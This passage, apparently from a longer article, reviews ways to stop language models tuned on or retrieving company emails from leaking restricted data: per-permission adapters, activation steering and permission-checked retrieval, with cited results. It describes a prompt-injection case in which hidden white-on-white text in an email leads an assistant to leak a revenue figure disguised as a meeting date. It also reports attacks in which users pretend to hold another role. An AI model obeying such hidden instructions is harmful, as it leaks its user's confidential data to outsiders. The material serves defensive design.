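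Email also makes the shortcut slower, because each new combination of recipients creates a new access list. The program makes about 500 million comparisons for a million files with 500 distinct lists, but 300 billion for a million emails with 300,000 distinct lists.

The rule prohibits almost every use of an archive that a developer has bought. Google's customers were never on the access lists for Spirit's emails, so they could not use a model tuned on those emails. Google might treat the sale as permission for its own staff to read the emails, but that permission would not extend to its customers. A buyer that wants to sell access to its model therefore has to rely on other defences, such as scrubbing.

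### Separate adapters for separate groups

A company can also apply the rule to parts of a model. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, group records that require the same credentials into security domains and train one LoRA adapter per domain. When Pettifer logs in, the system looks up her permissions and attaches the finance adapter. Owen gets the Leeds adapter. His answers never use weights trained on the pay folder, so this design gives the same kind of guarantee as Bhatt and colleagues' rule.

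The team tested the design on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with four public data sets divided by subject. With one domain's adapter attached, membership inference ranked that domain's training text above text from other domains 93 to 100 per cent of the time. This confirms that the system attached the right adapter. Such a score would be alarming in an attack, but here the adapter's users are already allowed to read the text it was trained on.

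Most employees need access to several domains at once, which is much harder to do well. The team tried three methods: attaching all the permitted adapters and averaging their effects, merging them into one adapter beforehand, and training a new adapter on the combined data. They tested each on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between using adapters for the right two domains and using adapters for the wrong ones.

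| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Attach both adapters | 20 | 27 |
| Merge the adapters | 18 | 21 |
| Train on the combined data | 59 | 62 |

A larger gap means permitted users gain more from the training. Attaching several adapters failed badly beyond two domains, and merging them also lost accuracy as the number of domains grew. Training on combined data remained accurate, but ten domains allow 1,023 combinations, and each document would belong to 512 of them. Jayaraman and colleagues expect a real organisation to need far fewer, since it has to cover only the combinations its staff have.

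More careful merging has not solved the problem. *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) compared plain averaging of adapters with a method that averages the direction and size of each adapter's changes separately. Both methods had almost the same accuracy on SimpleQA, about 0.5 per cent for Llama and 1.2 per cent for Mistral, which is too low to show which would work better in a useful product.

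In the same experiments, membership inference scored about 61 per cent. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues take any score above chance as a sign that their system does not strictly isolate the data, whereas Jayaraman and colleagues take a high score as a sign of good separation. For an employer, the more useful test would be to ask the model about domains whose adapters are not attached. The *PermDoRA* design also gives every user a shared adapter, so if the company trained it on restricted messages, those messages would leak to everyone.

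Other designs reduce the need to combine adapters. *AC-LoRA* (Lazier and colleagues, 2025) selects adapters by both the user's permissions and their similarity to the question, so a question about a lawsuit need not involve the finance adapter. On two data sets, this method matched or beat other ways of mixing adapters. A company can also quickly retrain the affected adapter after a deletion, as in an earlier system that *SEQR* (2025) describes.

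One department's messages may be too few to train a good model, however, and *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2024) argues that a single department's emails may not teach a model to write well for the whole organisation. For this situation, Segal and colleagues developed an earlier form of their two-model defence, in which the company assigns each permission group to one of the two halves. For finance staff, the company takes the model that has not seen the finance documents and tunes a copy on those documents. Both models have then been trained on the finance documents, so finance staff can get the secrets in them.

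Groups that share secrets have to go in the same half. At the manufacturer, finance, legal and personnel all discuss Harrow, and if other departments share secrets with them, nearly the whole company could end up in one half. The method also breaks Bhatt and colleagues' rule, because Owen's answers draw on models trained on messages he isn't allowed to read, so his employer again has to estimate how much could leak. Segal and colleagues report performance comparable to that of unprotected models, but they tested on recipes and film reviews because companies don't publish data with access restrictions. In the review data, each film stood in for a permission group.

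### One model that adjusts to the user

A company could instead keep one model and change how it computes answers for each user. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* does this by altering activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. The program first runs sample questions for each department through the model and averages the activations to get a reference point for that department. When someone in sales asks a question, the program measures how far the activations are from the sales reference point. The model answers normally if they are close and refuses if they are very far away. If they are in between, the program moves the activations towards the sales point and away from the points of departments whose information the user may not see.

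The team tested three models with questions about five departments. The rate of restricted terms in the answers was 0.5 to 0.9 per cent, compared with 1.8 to 3.3 per cent when the prompt only stated the access rules. Attackers who pretended to have another role succeeded 8 to 10 per cent of the time, down from 28 to 31 per cent. That is still too often for a pay folder, because if each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance, an employee who made 20 attempts would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

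Counting restricted terms also misses paraphrases. The researchers didn't tune the models on confidential messages first, so the results don't show how well the method would stop a model from revealing a memorised email.

Telling a model the rules and relying on it to follow them is weaker still. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a test in which even GPT-4.1 struggled when several access rules interacted. Newer models may do better, but Owen could still try to talk the model out of a refusal, which wouldn't work if the system had never attached the relevant adapter.

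### Retrieval with permission checks

The strictest retrieval systems check permissions inside the database, so that a forbidden record never reaches the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for retrieval, describes a test in which this reduced leaks between separate customers' data from two in 1,000 queries (0.2 per cent) to none. A true leak rate of up to about 0.3 per cent could still produce no leaks in 1,000 queries, so the design is better evidence of protection than the count.

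The check, like Bhatt and colleagues' rule, depends on accurate labels. The survey reports that one group of retrieval defences remained vulnerable when 5 to 10 per cent of the permission labels were wrong. Systems that have to infer what is confidential do worse than those that look it up. One filter for company secrets caught only 74 per cent of cases when users didn't name the project they were asking about.

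Retrieval can leak information even when every label is right, because people other than the one asking may read the answer. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that ordinary permission rules have little control over what a model writes once it has the text. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting. In white text on a white background, he hides an instruction for her assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that number as the day of the month. When Alice asks for a reply, the assistant finds the figure of $7 million in her mailbox and drafts one suggesting 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends it, which reveals the revenue to Bob.

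Her permissions were correct, and an output filter would have only a date to check. Bhatt and colleagues propose checking the permissions of everyone in the conversation before the model receives any document. If Bob may not read the revenue report, the assistant has to leave it out or ask Alice for consent. The drawback is that each new participant can reduce what the assistant may use. When Pettifer writes to Owen, the assistant may use only the holiday notice from the five documents in the earlier example.

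A tuned model needs the same check. Pettifer is allowed to use the model trained on the Harrow thread, but if it helps her write to Owen, it could put the price in her email. The assistant has to switch to a model trained only on documents that Owen is also allowed to read. If Owen were outside the company, the assistant would normally have to use a general public model.

Supporters of fine-tuning argue that retrieval teaches a model less about the business. Bhatt and colleagues cite a study of agriculture to argue that tuning embeds a company's knowledge more effectively, and say it also lowers running costs because prompts can be shorter. Segal and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that retrieval alone may not give a model a new writing style or specialist vocabulary. Neither team compares the two approaches on workplace messages. Microsoft, which sells both, says retrieval may be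 enough for broad questions or information that changes daily, and recommends tuning for repetitive tasks that depend on stable content or a particular style.

A company can tune a model on letters and templates that all staff may read, and use retrieval for information about pay reviews and takeovers. Owen's salary letter would then have the company's layout and tone, but the assistant could fetch the 4.5 per cent figure only once he had permission to read it.
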